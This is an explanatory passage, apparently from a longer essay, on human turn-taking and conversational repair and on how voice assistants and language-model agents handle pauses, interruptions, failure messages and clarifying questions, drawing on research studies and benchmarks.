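Tanya Stivers and colleagues tested the rules in 2009 by timing replies to yes-or-no questions in videos of everyday conversation in ten languages from around the world. The mean gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a later overview. Averages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. Across the languages, replies came sooner when they confirmed what the questioner had suggested, when they included a nod or other visible response, and when the questioner was looking at the person answering. *Gesture, spatial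 cognition and the evolution of language* reports that the typical gap in sign languages is also about 200 milliseconds.

Some figures fall outside this range. In Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, 62 questions and answers had an average gap of 0.75 seconds, which *Expanded transition spaces* treats with some caution because the methods differed. *Human turn-taking development* cites newer work on 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds. These averages depend partly on what the researchers count as a turn and which kinds of turn they include, but all of them are under a second.

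People can't plan speech in 200 milliseconds. In laboratory tests, they need at least 600 milliseconds to name a picture with a single word and more than 1,500 to describe a scene in a simple sentence, according to *The Timing of Utterance Planning in Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Someone who replies after 200 milliseconds must therefore have started planning before the other person finished, at least 400 milliseconds before for a single word and more than 1,300 for a simple sentence. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict how a turn will end and prepare their reply before it does.

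Mattias Heldner and Jens Edlund had objected that prediction might be unnecessary. In their recordings, between 41 and 45 per cent of changes of speaker came after a gap of more than 200 milliseconds, which they thought was long enough for a listener to react to the silence. Levinson and Torreira replied that 200 milliseconds is far too short. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain brief silences, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds just to recognise that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between even two prepared answers takes another 350. A listener who only reacted to silence would therefore need about 550 milliseconds, but between 70 and 82 per cent of changes of speaker happen within 500.

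More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people listened to turns from real conversations while researchers recorded their brain activity. When a turn's ending was predictable, signs of preparation appeared about 1,200 milliseconds before it. *Timing in Conversation* reports that later experiments, including one built around a quiz, confirmed that speakers begin planning during their partner's turn. How listeners predict the end so well is less clear, since a speaker can extend almost any sentence.

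### Waiting for silence

Until recently, most voice systems reacted to silence, which Levinson and Torreira think people mostly do not do. Uberti and Malkani (2026), both engineers at OpenAI, describe the company's older designs in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. A small program called a turn detector estimated when the user had finished, and the much larger language model could start its reply only after that. In the simplest version, a **cascade**, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and a third program reads it aloud.

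The detector usually ends the user's turn after a fixed stretch of silence. Suppose Ana says to a voice assistant, "Move my meeting with Priya to", looks at her calendar for 0.9 seconds, and adds "Thursday". Suppose the assistant takes 0.7 seconds to reply after the detector ends her turn. The table shows what happens with different silence thresholds.

| Silence threshold | During Ana's 0.9-second pause | Delay before every reply |
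|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | The assistant takes the turn | 1.0 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | The assistant takes the turn | 1.2 seconds |
| 1.0 seconds | The assistant waits | 1.7 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | The assistant waits | 2.2 seconds |

With a threshold of half a second, the detector fires while Ana is still looking at her calendar. The assistant starts to speak 1.2 seconds after "to", perhaps to ask which day she means, when she is already saying "Thursday". With a threshold of one second, she can finish her sentence, but she then has to wait 1.7 seconds after every request, even a short one like "stop the timer". A faster language model would help only a little, because even an instant reply would come after the one-second threshold, which is about five times the usual gap between people.

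People also read meaning into delays, such as Michael's pause before he declined the offer of shopping. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone caller who asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, he answers his own question, "Probably not." A voice assistant with a long silence threshold would regularly produce similar pauses that carry no meaning.

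No threshold works well, because the pauses within a turn are often longer than the gaps between speakers. For *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors and had three people label every stretch of speech, using categories from conversation analysis. The median pause within a turn was 0.51 seconds, while the median gap between speakers who did not overlap was 0.38 seconds. The 1974 rules predict this difference, because a speaker goes on only after everyone else has had a chance to start.

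So a half-second silence threshold should mistake about half of all pauses for the end of a turn. In the TurnBench tests, OpenAI's silence-based detector made this mistake at 52.5 per cent of pauses, but it caught 95.5 per cent of real turn endings. Another OpenAI detector, which waits longer when the words suggest an unfinished sentence, made the mistake at only 1.8 per cent of pauses, but it caught just 30 per cent of real endings within the three seconds allowed.

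The best result came from a program called VAP (voice activity projection), which continuously predicts whether each person is about to speak. It caught 84.5 per cent of the endings and misfired at 5.5 per cent of the pauses, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds. This is much closer to what people do, but not equal to it. Leaving interruptions aside, the actors began speaking a median of 151 milliseconds *before* the other person finished. (They overlapped more than people do in ordinary telephone calls, partly because some of the recordings were arguments.)

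### Models that listen while they speak

A **full-duplex** model listens and speaks at the same time, as people can on a telephone but not on a walkie-talkie. It needs no separate turn detector because the model that produces the speech also controls its timing.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that handles turn-taking in frames of 80 milliseconds. In each frame, the model receives the latest slice of the user's speech and produces one item of output. When silent, it can stay silent or take the turn. When speaking, it can produce the next piece of a word, pause, or give up the turn. To say "mhm" while the user is talking, it takes the turn, produces one word and gives the turn up again.

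The procedure resembles the 1974 rules but has no transition-relevance places. The model may start to speak in any frame and must learn from its training conversations when to do so. Chen and colleagues added this ability to Alibaba's existing Qwen3-Omni model with about 30 hours of computing on a single processor. Moshi, an earlier full-duplex model from the French laboratory Kyutai, learned from 7 million hours of audio.

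OpenAI brought the approach to a wide audience in July 2026 with GPT-Live, the model behind ChatGPT's voice feature. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that the company's previous system could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn. GPT-Live instead chooses many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause or interrupt. It passes harder questions to a separate model and can keep talking while that model works.

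### How well the new systems do

Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test conversations. One of the most widely used, Full-Duplex-Bench, covers pauses, backchannels, smooth changes of speaker and interruptions. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts it to French, predicts that how well a model handles pauses will depend only weakly on the language, since the model mainly has to detect silence. A conversation analyst would probably disagree, because whether a silence falls inside a turn depends on the words before it. A model that ignores those words can only guess from how long the silence lasts.

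*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems in August and September 2026 by playing them the same synthetic speech. The pause test put 1.5 seconds of silence between two parts of a sentence. In the interruption test, the user cut in with an unrelated request, and the system had to answer that instead. A third test required the system to give at least one backchannel during the user's long turn without taking over. In a fourth, the system had to carry on with its own answer when the user said "ok" or "mhm". The table gives the share of tests each system passed.

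| System | Waits through a pause | Gives a backchannel | Carries on after the user's "mhm" | Handles an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 77% | 60% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-Realtime 2.1 (OpenAI) | 87% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Live (Google) | 46% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| PersonaPlex (Nvidia) | 75% | 83% | 77% | 93% |
| Moshi | 29% | 78% | 70% | 36% |
| Freeze-Omni | 50% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
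| Cascade with a 0.5-second threshold | 0% | 5% | 100% | 23% |

The cascade's threshold guaranteed that it would take the turn in every pause. It also got a perfect score for carrying on after "mhm", only because it does not process incoming speech while it speaks. The same limitation that produces a high score on one test can therefore ruin the score on another. Moshi and PersonaPlex gave more backchannels than the other systems but answered few of the spoken questions correctly.

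GPT-Live has the best overall timing in these tests, but its result for pauses is misleading. Its speech took about 1.5 seconds to travel over the network and reach the test recordings, so it often seemed to wait when it had spoken during the pause. Its server reports when the speech was produced, which let He and colleagues subtract the delay. After this correction, the number of pauses in which GPT-Live spoke rose from 7 to 28 out of 30, and its overall timing score fell from 86 to 56 per cent. The instructions may partly explain why it spoke so often, because they asked the model to correct the user's grammar on request, and some of its remarks in the pauses were corrections that nobody had asked for. The other two hosted systems, GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live, do not report these times, so network delay may have raised their scores too.

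Without the delay, GPT-Live also began 21 of its 30 ordinary replies between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds before the user finished. The benchmark classifies any start more than 0.05 seconds early as a false start, though the TurnBench actors regularly started earlier than that. An early start can be a sign of good prediction, but a model that also speaks in nearly every pause hasn't learned to distinguish an unfinished sentence from a finished one.

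Other full-duplex models face the same trade-off. On Full-Duplex-Bench, a version of Qwen3-Omni described in *D2* (2026) took its turn 99.2 per cent of the time, after about half a second, and yielded to 99.5 per cent of interruptions, but it waited through only 21.3 per cent of the synthetic pauses. BayLing-Duplex waited through 72.2 per cent but took more than five seconds to reply. Continuous listening lets these models handle interruptions well, but they still have trouble combining quick replies with waiting through pauses.

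Users are nevertheless getting better service than the cascades gave them. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime 2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. Speak, a language-learning company, found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than earlier turn-based systems did. This is a demanding use because learners pause a lot. Google released Gemini 3.8 Live, a newer version than the one in the table, on 15 September 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*.

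Interruptions are also hard to detect, because a user who says "yeah" may only be showing that they are listening, or may be about to say "yeah, but that's the wrong Thursday". At the first sound, nobody can tell a backchannel from an interruption. In TurnBench, OpenAI's silence-based detector reacted in under 0.2 seconds but mistook 46 per cent of backchannels and stray noises for interruptions. VAP took about a second, caught 94.5 per cent of the real interruptions and mistook 11 per cent of the backchannels and noises for interruptions. By comparison, the actors kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds after someone interrupted them.

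Every system in TurnBench mistook more backchannels and noises for interruptions in casual chat than in arguments, where listeners say "mm hm" less often. This matters for home use, but the audio in both TurnBench and InteractionBench is very different from a family talking around an Amazon Echo. TurnBench's recordings come from a studio, and InteractionBench uses a few synthetic voices with no background noise.

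### What typed chat leaves out

Typed chat avoids the problem of detecting the end of a turn because the user passes the turn to the model by pressing "send". The user can check a calendar or spend ten minutes on one sentence without being cut off. Uberti and Malkani point out that the older voice systems inherited their turn-by-turn design from text models, which take turns in this way.

The disadvantage is that the model receives only the finished message. Suppose Ana types "Send Priya the budget summary", stops for twenty seconds to wonder whether Priya needs more than that, deletes "summary" and presses "send". The model receives "Send Priya the budget". If Ana had been speaking to Ben, he would have heard her hesitate and change her mind, and he could have asked whether she meant the summary or the full budget. Speakers fix most of their own trouble during the turn, where listeners can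 hear them do it, but a typed message leaves out the pauses and corrections that would show which part was difficult.

Ana also gets no backchannels while she types. When she explains a long job to Ben in person, he says "mm hm" as she talks, and if he stops, she can tell that he is no longer following. He can also ask a question after any sentence. When she types a ten-sentence message to the model, it can't ask anything until she sends the whole message. If it misreads the second sentence, she can't find out until she has written the remaining eight, which may all depend on the second.

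She also learns less from the timing of a chatbot's reply. Ben's 0.9-second silence hinted at trouble before he spoke. A chatbot may be slow because the question is hard, the attached file is long or the server is busy, and a quick answer doesn't show that the request was clear.

Finally, the user can't keep the turn after pressing "send". People messaging friends often split a thought in two, and the friend waits for the rest. If Ana sends "Can you send Priya the budget" and starts typing "just the summary", the model starts replying to the first message immediately. The voice assistant made the same mistake when it spoke during her pause, although here Ana caused it by pressing the button. This does little harm if the model only writes an answer, because she can send the rest and get a new one. But an agent may already have sent the email, and she can't stop an agent that is already acting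 just by talking over it.

Talking to the agent might not solve this. GPT-Live handles the conversation but passes the work to another model, and OpenAI's sample code for connecting it to Codex, the company's coding agent, puts the context of the conversation into a written prompt. GPT-Live might detect Ana's pause before "the budget", but the agent that acts on her request would receive that information only if the prompt included it.

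## Voice assistants in the home

Amazon's Echo is a speaker with microphones and no screen. Until recently, its assistant, Alexa, worked from commands. A user said the wake word "Alexa" and then a request, software turned the speech into text, and a program matched the text to one of the available actions. If nothing matched, the request failed, even when everyone else in the room had understood it.

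For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018) gave an Echo to five households for a month each. Three were couples and two were families with two children. A recorder next to each Echo kept only the last minute of sound. When it detected the word "Alexa", it saved that minute and recorded the next one, continuing if someone said the word again. The recordings therefore include what led up to a request and what people said about the reply. They total more than six hours and contain 883 requests.

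For *First users' interactions with voice-controlled virtual assistants*, Barthel, Helmer and Reineke (2023) built a copy of the recorder and compared its recordings with Amazon's log in one German household. The recorder missed 18 per cent of the commands, while the log left out a third, mostly instructions to stop or to change the volume.

### A request in the middle of dinner

The published examples come from one family, the Kents, about a week after their Echo arrived. Susan and Carl are having dinner on Mother's Day with their children, Emma and Liam, who are around ten. Susan says that "in a minute" she would like to play "Beat the Intro", a game of guessing songs from their first few seconds. Liam says "oh no". Susan starts her request to Alexa anyway, and Carl reminds Liam that it is Mother's Day. Susan tells Liam to keep eating his "orange stuff", and Carl adds "and your green stuff".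 Susan says "Alexa" twice, and Carl adds "and your brown stuff" before she finishes her request.

Users leave a short gap after the wake word, and in one family, Carl fits a remark into it. Porcheron and colleagues suggest that people hear "Alexa" as a complete unit, so its end is a transition-relevance place, where someone else can speak. After the request, the family tends to go quiet, which helps the device pick up the words and lets everyone hear the reply. Everyone at the table has to cooperate to start a game, though only one person speaks to the device.

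The family also has to settle who may use Alexa. Later in the meal, Emma says "Alexa" and Susan tells her to hold on. Emma continues more loudly with "resume music" and laughs when the music starts. The children have a running joke where they try to play songs their parents don't want to hear. Alexa responds to the request but has no access to the dispute over whose turn it was. The University of Gothenburg's *Laughter reveals how we use AI at home* reports a similar pattern in recordings of other families with a new voice assistant. The families laughed mostly about the people around the assistant and rarely about the technology.

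Porcheron and colleagues deny that the device takes part in the conversations in which people use it. They base their argument on the adjacency pair. Between people, a reply helps to settle what the previous turn was, and the first speaker can accept that reading or object. When Alexa replies to Susan's instruction as if it were a question, nobody at the table considers whether she might have asked one. They treat the reply as a fault and try again. Porcheron and colleagues therefore use the terms "input" and "output", and advise designers to think about requests and responses instead of conversations.

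The Kents, however, had each other to talk to. For *Doing Virtual Companionship with Alexa*, Hall, Albert and Peel (2024) filmed a woman they call Annabelle, who has dementia and lives alone with an Echo. She moves between talking to herself and making remarks that call for a response, and some of her complaints blame the device directly. The evidence is about half an hour of selected clips of one person, but it suggests that whether people treat a device as a participant depends partly on who else is in the room.

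### Progressivity

**Progressivity** is the tendency of participants to keep an interaction moving towards its next step. Fischer, Reeves and colleagues (2019) studied it in the same Echo recordings in *Progressivity for Voice Interface Design*. They used earlier work by Tanya Stivers and Jeffrey Robinson, who found that when people ask each other questions, an answer is preferred to any other kind of response. Someone who can't answer usually explains why, for example by saying that they haven't looked. If the person asked doesn't reply, someone else may answer for them, because getting an answer matters more than who gives it.

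Repair interrupts a conversation so that it can move forward. Ben's question "The whole thing?" delayed the email to Priya by a few seconds, but sending the wrong file would have caused a longer delay later.

Fischer and colleagues divide an exchange with Alexa into a request, a response and the user's reaction. In the simplest case, a man named Rob asks for a radio station. After 3.3 seconds Alexa names the station and starts playing it. Rob says nothing, which shows that he has what he wanted. Only a minority of the 883 requests went this smoothly.

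### What a failure message tells the user

After their game, Emma asks her mother to get Alexa to play a "normal quiz". Susan tells Alexa to "set us a family quiz", and Alexa replies that it can't find the answer to the question it heard. Emma tries again without "us", stressing "set", and Alexa says it doesn't have the answer to that question. Liam adds "please", which makes the others laugh, and Alexa says it wasn't able to understand the question. Carl then loudly says just "family quiz".

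Fischer and colleagues end their transcript there, as an example of blocked progress. The longer version in Porcheron and colleagues ends more successfully. Carl tries "enable family quiz", Alexa asks whether they want to enable "Neil Family Quiz", and Susan shouts "YES!"

The trouble source was probably the word "set", which Alexa did not recognise as a command for starting a quiz. The failure messages did not point to it. Their words "question" and "answer" implied that someone had asked for a fact, and "heard" implied a problem with the sound. The family made small changes to their phrasing and pronunciation but kept "set" in three requests in a row. Carl eventually found a verb that worked.

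Rob was more successful with a request for white noise. He first asked Alexa to "start white noise", drawing out the word "start", and Alexa said, "I'm having trouble understanding." After 2.9 seconds he repeated the request with a shorter "start", and the noise began. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the message gave him enough information to correct his request, because he treated the problem as one of pronunciation and changed how he said the word.

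The wording may have helped less than this suggests. Alexa's third message to the Kents also mentioned understanding, but it didn't lead them to the right verb. Rob probably had a problem that a clearer repetition could fix, while the Kents needed a different word. If a message fits both problems, users can't tell from it which one they have.

In one attempt to start "Beat the Intro", Alexa gave a more useful reply, asking whether Emma wanted to hear a station for "b b intro". This told her both what the software had recognised and what it was about to do, and she said "no" before the question was over. The wrong station didn't play, though the game still didn't start. Twice during these attempts, Alexa didn't respond to a request, leaving silences of 5 and 4.5 seconds, and Emma's only explanation was "she didn't like that".

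Fischer and colleagues recommend that designers write replies that give the user something to use in their next move. A reply might repeat the words the software recognised, or name the word that didn't fit. But longer replies make the user wait, so the researchers suggest short ones when someone has failed several times and wants to start again.

### How often people give up

Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, counted the breakdowns nine German families had with Alexa over five weeks. The families had 17 adults and 11 children aged 6 to 11, and made an average of 519 requests each. For every 100 requests, 10.8 breakdowns ended with the user giving up, and only about two ended in a successful repair. Users left roughly 85 per cent of breakdowns unrepaired, whereas people talking to each other usually repair trouble quickly.

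Families with more abandoned requests were less satisfied with Alexa, but successful repairs made no detectable difference to satisfaction. Simple repetition became about half as common in the second part of the study. Children and adults did not differ significantly in how they attempted repairs, though nine families are too few to rule out a difference.

In one episode, two children ask Alexa seven times, with small variations, what the most agile animal in the world is. The German word for "most agile", *gelenkigste*, sounds a little like the words for "most venomous" and "longest", and Alexa tells them about the sea wasp and the blue whale. These replies are good next-turn evidence, because the children can work out from them which word Alexa substituted. But the children have already used the right word. They repeat it, more loudly at one point, and after Alexa says that it likes seahorses,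 they give up.

Speech recognition errors explain only part of the trouble. In six other German households, Barthel and colleagues found errors in 8 per cent of Alexa's transcripts of 5,502 commands. Some correctly transcribed requests fail too. In another episode from Mavrina and colleagues, a boy asks what he can do with his mother and sister. Alexa transcribes the request correctly but doesn't respond. A woman, presumably his mother, then asks for events in their city today, and this also fails despite a correct transcript. She succeeds when she drops "today".

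Assistants also struggled when the user was the one who hadn't understood. A person who misses a question can say "huh?", and the other person will normally repeat it. Galbraith (2024), in *An analysis of dialogue repair in virtual assistants*, tried this with Google Assistant and Siri in English and Spanish. Galbraith made requests that needed more detail, such as setting an alarm, waited for the assistant to ask for it, and said "huh?" twice. Google Assistant cancelled the request or stayed silent in 90 per cent of its 40 replies. Siri asked again in 42.5 per cent. (The 90 per cent may overstate the problem, because once the assistant had cancelled a request, the second "huh?" had little left to repair.)

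In a second test, Galbraith replaced the key part of a request with nonsense syllables, as in "play the song ta-ta-TA". Neither assistant ever said "huh?" in response. Their most common response was to take the syllables literally, for example by looking for a street with the nonsense name. The assistants could neither use nor respond to "huh?", one of the simplest forms of second-position repair.

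### An Alexa that corrects itself

Users often fail to repair a breakdown, but the assistant could try. Cuadra, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this with 101 university students in *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*. Each student asked Alexa to give directions, message a friend, set a reminder and play relaxing music. For some students Alexa made planned mistakes, such as playing heavy metal. For some it also offered a correction, saying "You don't seem pleased. Did I get that wrong?" The researchers had scripted Alexa to appear to notice mistakes, and they told the students to imagine that it could see their reactions through a camera.

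| | Alexa offered no correction | Alexa offered a correction |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | Students felt most successful (22 students) | They felt somewhat less successful, and Alexa seemed anxious (30) |
| Mistake | They felt least successful by far (30) | They felt much more successful than without a correction (19) |

Students in Cuadra and colleagues' experiment preferred an Alexa that made no mistakes. The researchers had expected a self-correcting Alexa to do best, partly because earlier experiments had found that people liked imperfect robots. When Alexa did make a mistake, correcting it raised the students' feeling of success by 2.3 standard deviations, while a needless correction lowered it by only 0.9.

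On these figures, a correction is worth offering if the chance of a mistake is above about 28 per cent, the point where the expected gain equals the expected loss. This rough rule covers only how people felt after four scripted tasks. It leaves out the consequences of the mistake itself, which would justify checking at a much lower chance of error before buying a plane ticket, for example.

Needless corrections also misled some students. Of the 30 who received them, 8 later said that Alexa had made mistakes and repaired them. Merely asking whether something was wrong had created what Suchman called a false alarm.

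### Assistants rebuilt on language models

All these findings concern assistants that match requests to commands. On supported Echo devices in the United States, Amazon has since replaced the standard Alexa with Alexa+, which is built on language models. Google has rebuilt its home assistant around its Gemini models. The Kents' problem with "set" should largely disappear, because a language model can recognise many ways of asking for a quiz.

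The new assistants should also cope better with follow-up questions. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a long-term case study of a user with Down syndrome, found that Alexa often lost context between turns, which became more of a problem as the user came to treat it as a conversational partner. The study suggests language models as a likely remedy because they can keep track of earlier turns. In *I want to continue the conversation, but she's gone*, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap between the practical tasks an Echo Dot could do for older adults and the company they wanted from it.

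*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared the two kinds of assistant in the same homes. Older adults used an ordinary Echo Dot for two weeks, then had access to a version of Alexa connected to ChatGPT for two more. A recorder ran while the Echo's blue light was on and for ten seconds afterwards, capturing people's first reactions to replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Situated Understanding of Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), reports that the language model was resilient in conversation but that people had to learn how to use it. Because everyone used the ordinary Alexa first, practice could account for some of the improvement.

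Users of voice assistants still face long waits. In *Alexa+ alla prova*, an Italian review, Moauro (2026) calls speed the new assistant's weak point. In a transcript by Sargent (2026), a woman with a learning disability asks Sentai, a speaker built on a language model, when her next reminder is and what it is for. A silence of 2.5 seconds follows, the same length as the Kents' wait after they first asked for a quiz. Full-duplex models could shorten such waits.

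Simple commands may even have become less reliable. The German reviewer Martin Thalberg had used Alexa for years for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and the radio. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he says he switched Alexa+ off after a week, complaining that Amazon had spoiled the things that used to work. Cohen, writing for the news site Forkast, likewise found that after a year neither company's new assistant could reliably control devices in the home. These are reviewers' judgments, not counts of failed requests, but one plausible explanation is that a command-based program handles the same recognised words the same way each time, while a language model has to select an action, and its selection can vary.

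Mistakes can also do more harm when an assistant can make bookings, because an unwanted booking may be harder to undo than an unwanted song. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* that Amazon has added voice checkout for bookings, and Wilmot (2026) reports in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* that Alexa+ can now book trips. Mavrina and colleagues had already found that the older Alexa acted on remarks not addressed to it.

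The Kents always knew when their quiz hadn't started, but a user may not realize that Alexa+ has booked the wrong weekend if they hear only a cheerful confirmation. If Alexa+ read back the dates before payment, a user who was listening could say "No, the weekend after".

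## When a machine should ask what was meant

Reading back the dates before a payment lets the user catch a mistake, but users don't want an assistant that checks every request. When people aren't sure what someone meant, they also choose between asking, which is second-position repair, and going with their best guess.

### Three ways to ask

Listeners mostly ask in one of three formats. Ben could have used any of them after Ana asked him to send Priya the budget.

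| Format | What Ben might say | What Ana has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeat the whole request |
| Specific request | "Send it to who?" | Supply the missing part |
| Offered reading | "The whole budget?" | Confirm it or correct it |

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied these formats in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Icelandic, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They filmed families and friends talking informally, often while they ate, cooked or played games. Listeners started 2,053 repairs in 48.5 hours of film, which gives the rate of one every 1.4 minutes. When repeated attempts at the same problem are left out, 95 per cent of repairs began within about four minutes of the previous one. The three formats accounted for an average of 92 per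 cent of cases across the languages.

The team concluded that listeners ask for clarification in the most specific format they can. Film doesn't show what a listener heard, so the evidence comes from comparing circumstances. The team estimated that a listener who asked would use an open request, such as "Huh?", 39 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions, but 76 to 78 per cent of the time if there was noise, two people had talked at once, or the listener was busy with something else. When a "Huh?" didn't clear things up, the chance that the next question would also be open was only 17 per cent.

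These figures are good evidence that people get more specific when they can, but weaker evidence that they always choose the most specific format possible, because listeners with no obvious distraction still said "Huh?" in 39 per cent of cases.

An open request is the easiest for the listener, averaging under four characters compared with 13 for an offered reading. But it makes the speaker say everything again, while an offered reading often needs only a "yeah" in reply. When listeners take on more of the work, the whole repair stays short. On average, the question and its answer together were about as long as the single turn they repaired.

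A typed request reaches a language model complete, with no noise or overlapping talk, so the model should seldom need the equivalent of "Huh?". In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding models, a user asks for code to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting the list and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder took three turns to get to the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B wrote code that sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking. GPT-5 Coder's question is an offered reading. It is also next-turn evidence, because a user who wanted the list grouped by topic would see the misunderstanding before the model wrote any code.

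### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has settled on one reading of a request, and that reading is right with probability p. If it is wrong, undoing the action costs L. A question that settles the matter costs c, including the time the user takes to read and answer it. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, while asking costs c whatever the answer turns out to be. So the agent should ask when

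(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose Ana asks an agent to tidy up the budget spreadsheet. The agent's reading of the request is 90 per cent likely to be right, and asking her a question would take two minutes. If a mistake would take 60 minutes to undo, acting at once would lose 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If it would take 10 minutes to undo, the average loss would be 1 minute, so the agent should go ahead. Asking and acting at once take up the same time on average when a mistake takes 20 minutes to undo.

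By the same sum, the agent has to be about 97 per cent sure before it skips a two-minute question if a mistake would waste an hour, but only 80 per cent sure if it would waste ten minutes. Some mistakes have no sensible L because they can't be undone, like the email to Priya once she has read all sixty pages of the budget.

The formula assumes that the question comes before the action, but an agent may not run into a problem until well into the job. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of a clarification changes as agents work through long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value by 10 per cent of the way through, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking led to worse results than never asking. This is a strong argument for asking about the goal before starting, even if the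 agent has only a mild doubt.

The hardest quantity to estimate is p. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the request leaves open. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state. When the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask for clarification. This method is easy to add to an existing agent, but it depends on the model's ratings being accurate. The threshold should fall as L rises.

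### Why people let misunderstandings stand

People don't calculate like this, but *We're running out of fuel* uses similar factors to explain why they leave misunderstandings unrepaired: whether anyone has noticed the misunderstanding, how much harm it will do, and how much trouble repairing it will cause.

The title comes from a disaster in which nobody noticed the misunderstanding. In January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 crashed on Long Island after circling above New York's JFK airport for an hour. The first officer had told the controller that the plane was running out of fuel, and the controller had answered "Okay". But the crew never said "mayday" or "pan pan", the standard words for an emergency, so the controller inferred that there wasn't one. The first officer seems to have believed the message had got through.

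In the formula, L was enormous, and (1 − p) × L far outweighed the trouble of asking a short question. But the controller had no doubt about what the crew meant, and so saw no reason to ask. US investigators later recommended that controllers watch for possible emergencies even when crews use non-standard wording. In other words, controllers should never treat their own reading as certain when a mistake would be catastrophic.

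Herbert Clark once ordered English breakfast tea in a café. The server asked, "That was Earl Grey?" and Clark said, "Right," though he knew the server had got it wrong. He later wrote that people may accept a misunderstanding because it seems too trivial, disruptive or embarrassing to correct. The exchange also shows a weakness of offered readings, which are easier to accept than to reject. A busy user whose agent asks "The whole budget?" may say yes for a similar reason.

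Embarrassment can keep people quiet even when lives are at stake. The paper cites JAL Cargo Flight 8054, which crashed shortly after take-off when the junior crew failed to question the captain's handling of the controls. Analysts attributed the crew's silence to deference.

This account covers more than the formula does, because it applies to the person who is misunderstood as well as the person who misunderstands, and it allows for either a misunderstanding or a request to repeat to be beneficial. A misheard order may bring a better tea, and asking a friend to repeat something can show interest. But the account's examples are hand-picked and the motives in them are partly guesswork, so it doesn't show how much each factor matters.

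An agent can't lose face by asking a question, so it should have less reason than a junior pilot to hold back. But its user may be less willing to correct misunderstandings. The paper describes an experiment in which people started fewer repairs when they knew they were chatting with a machine. If users let more misunderstandings go, the machine has more reason to ask.

### How often language models ask

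The modern measurements start with Clark's idea of grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took written conversations in which one person was teaching, supporting or persuading another. They cut each conversation off before a turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader and had GPT-3.5 write that turn. Then they counted three kinds of grounding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see".

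GPT-3.5's turns were 77.5 per cent less likely than human turns to contain any of these. The teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8 per cent of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.6 per cent. In one lesson, a student learning English says they are the class leader, like a president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 replies that this is great to hear and that being class leader is a big responsibility.

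In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real users talking to ChatGPT's models and Bing Chat. The models clarified in 2 per cent of their turns, a third as often as their users but at the same rate as people who played the assistant in comparison conversations.

Users corrected or reworded something in about a fifth of their turns with the language models, compared with at most 7 per cent with the human assistants. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models needed to ask what users meant more often than the human assistants did. Instead, the models gave users more than they had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. A long answer that covers several interpretations of a request can replace a question, but the user then has to find the relevant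 part.

In both studies a language model did the counting, after the researchers had checked its labels against a sample of their own. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026) show why such checks matter in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*. They had models mark the repairs that listeners started in two collections of human conversation, one of them in Dutch. The models agreed only weakly with human annotators, especially on whether someone was signalling trouble. They relied on the wording instead of the context, and gave plausible explanations for their mistakes. "What?", for example, can ask for a repeat or express surprise, and the word alone doesn't show which. A clarifying question is probably easier to spot than a repair, so the counts of the models' own questions may be more reliable than the counts of users' corrections. Assistants have to recognise the same signals from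 their users, so they may make similar mistakes.

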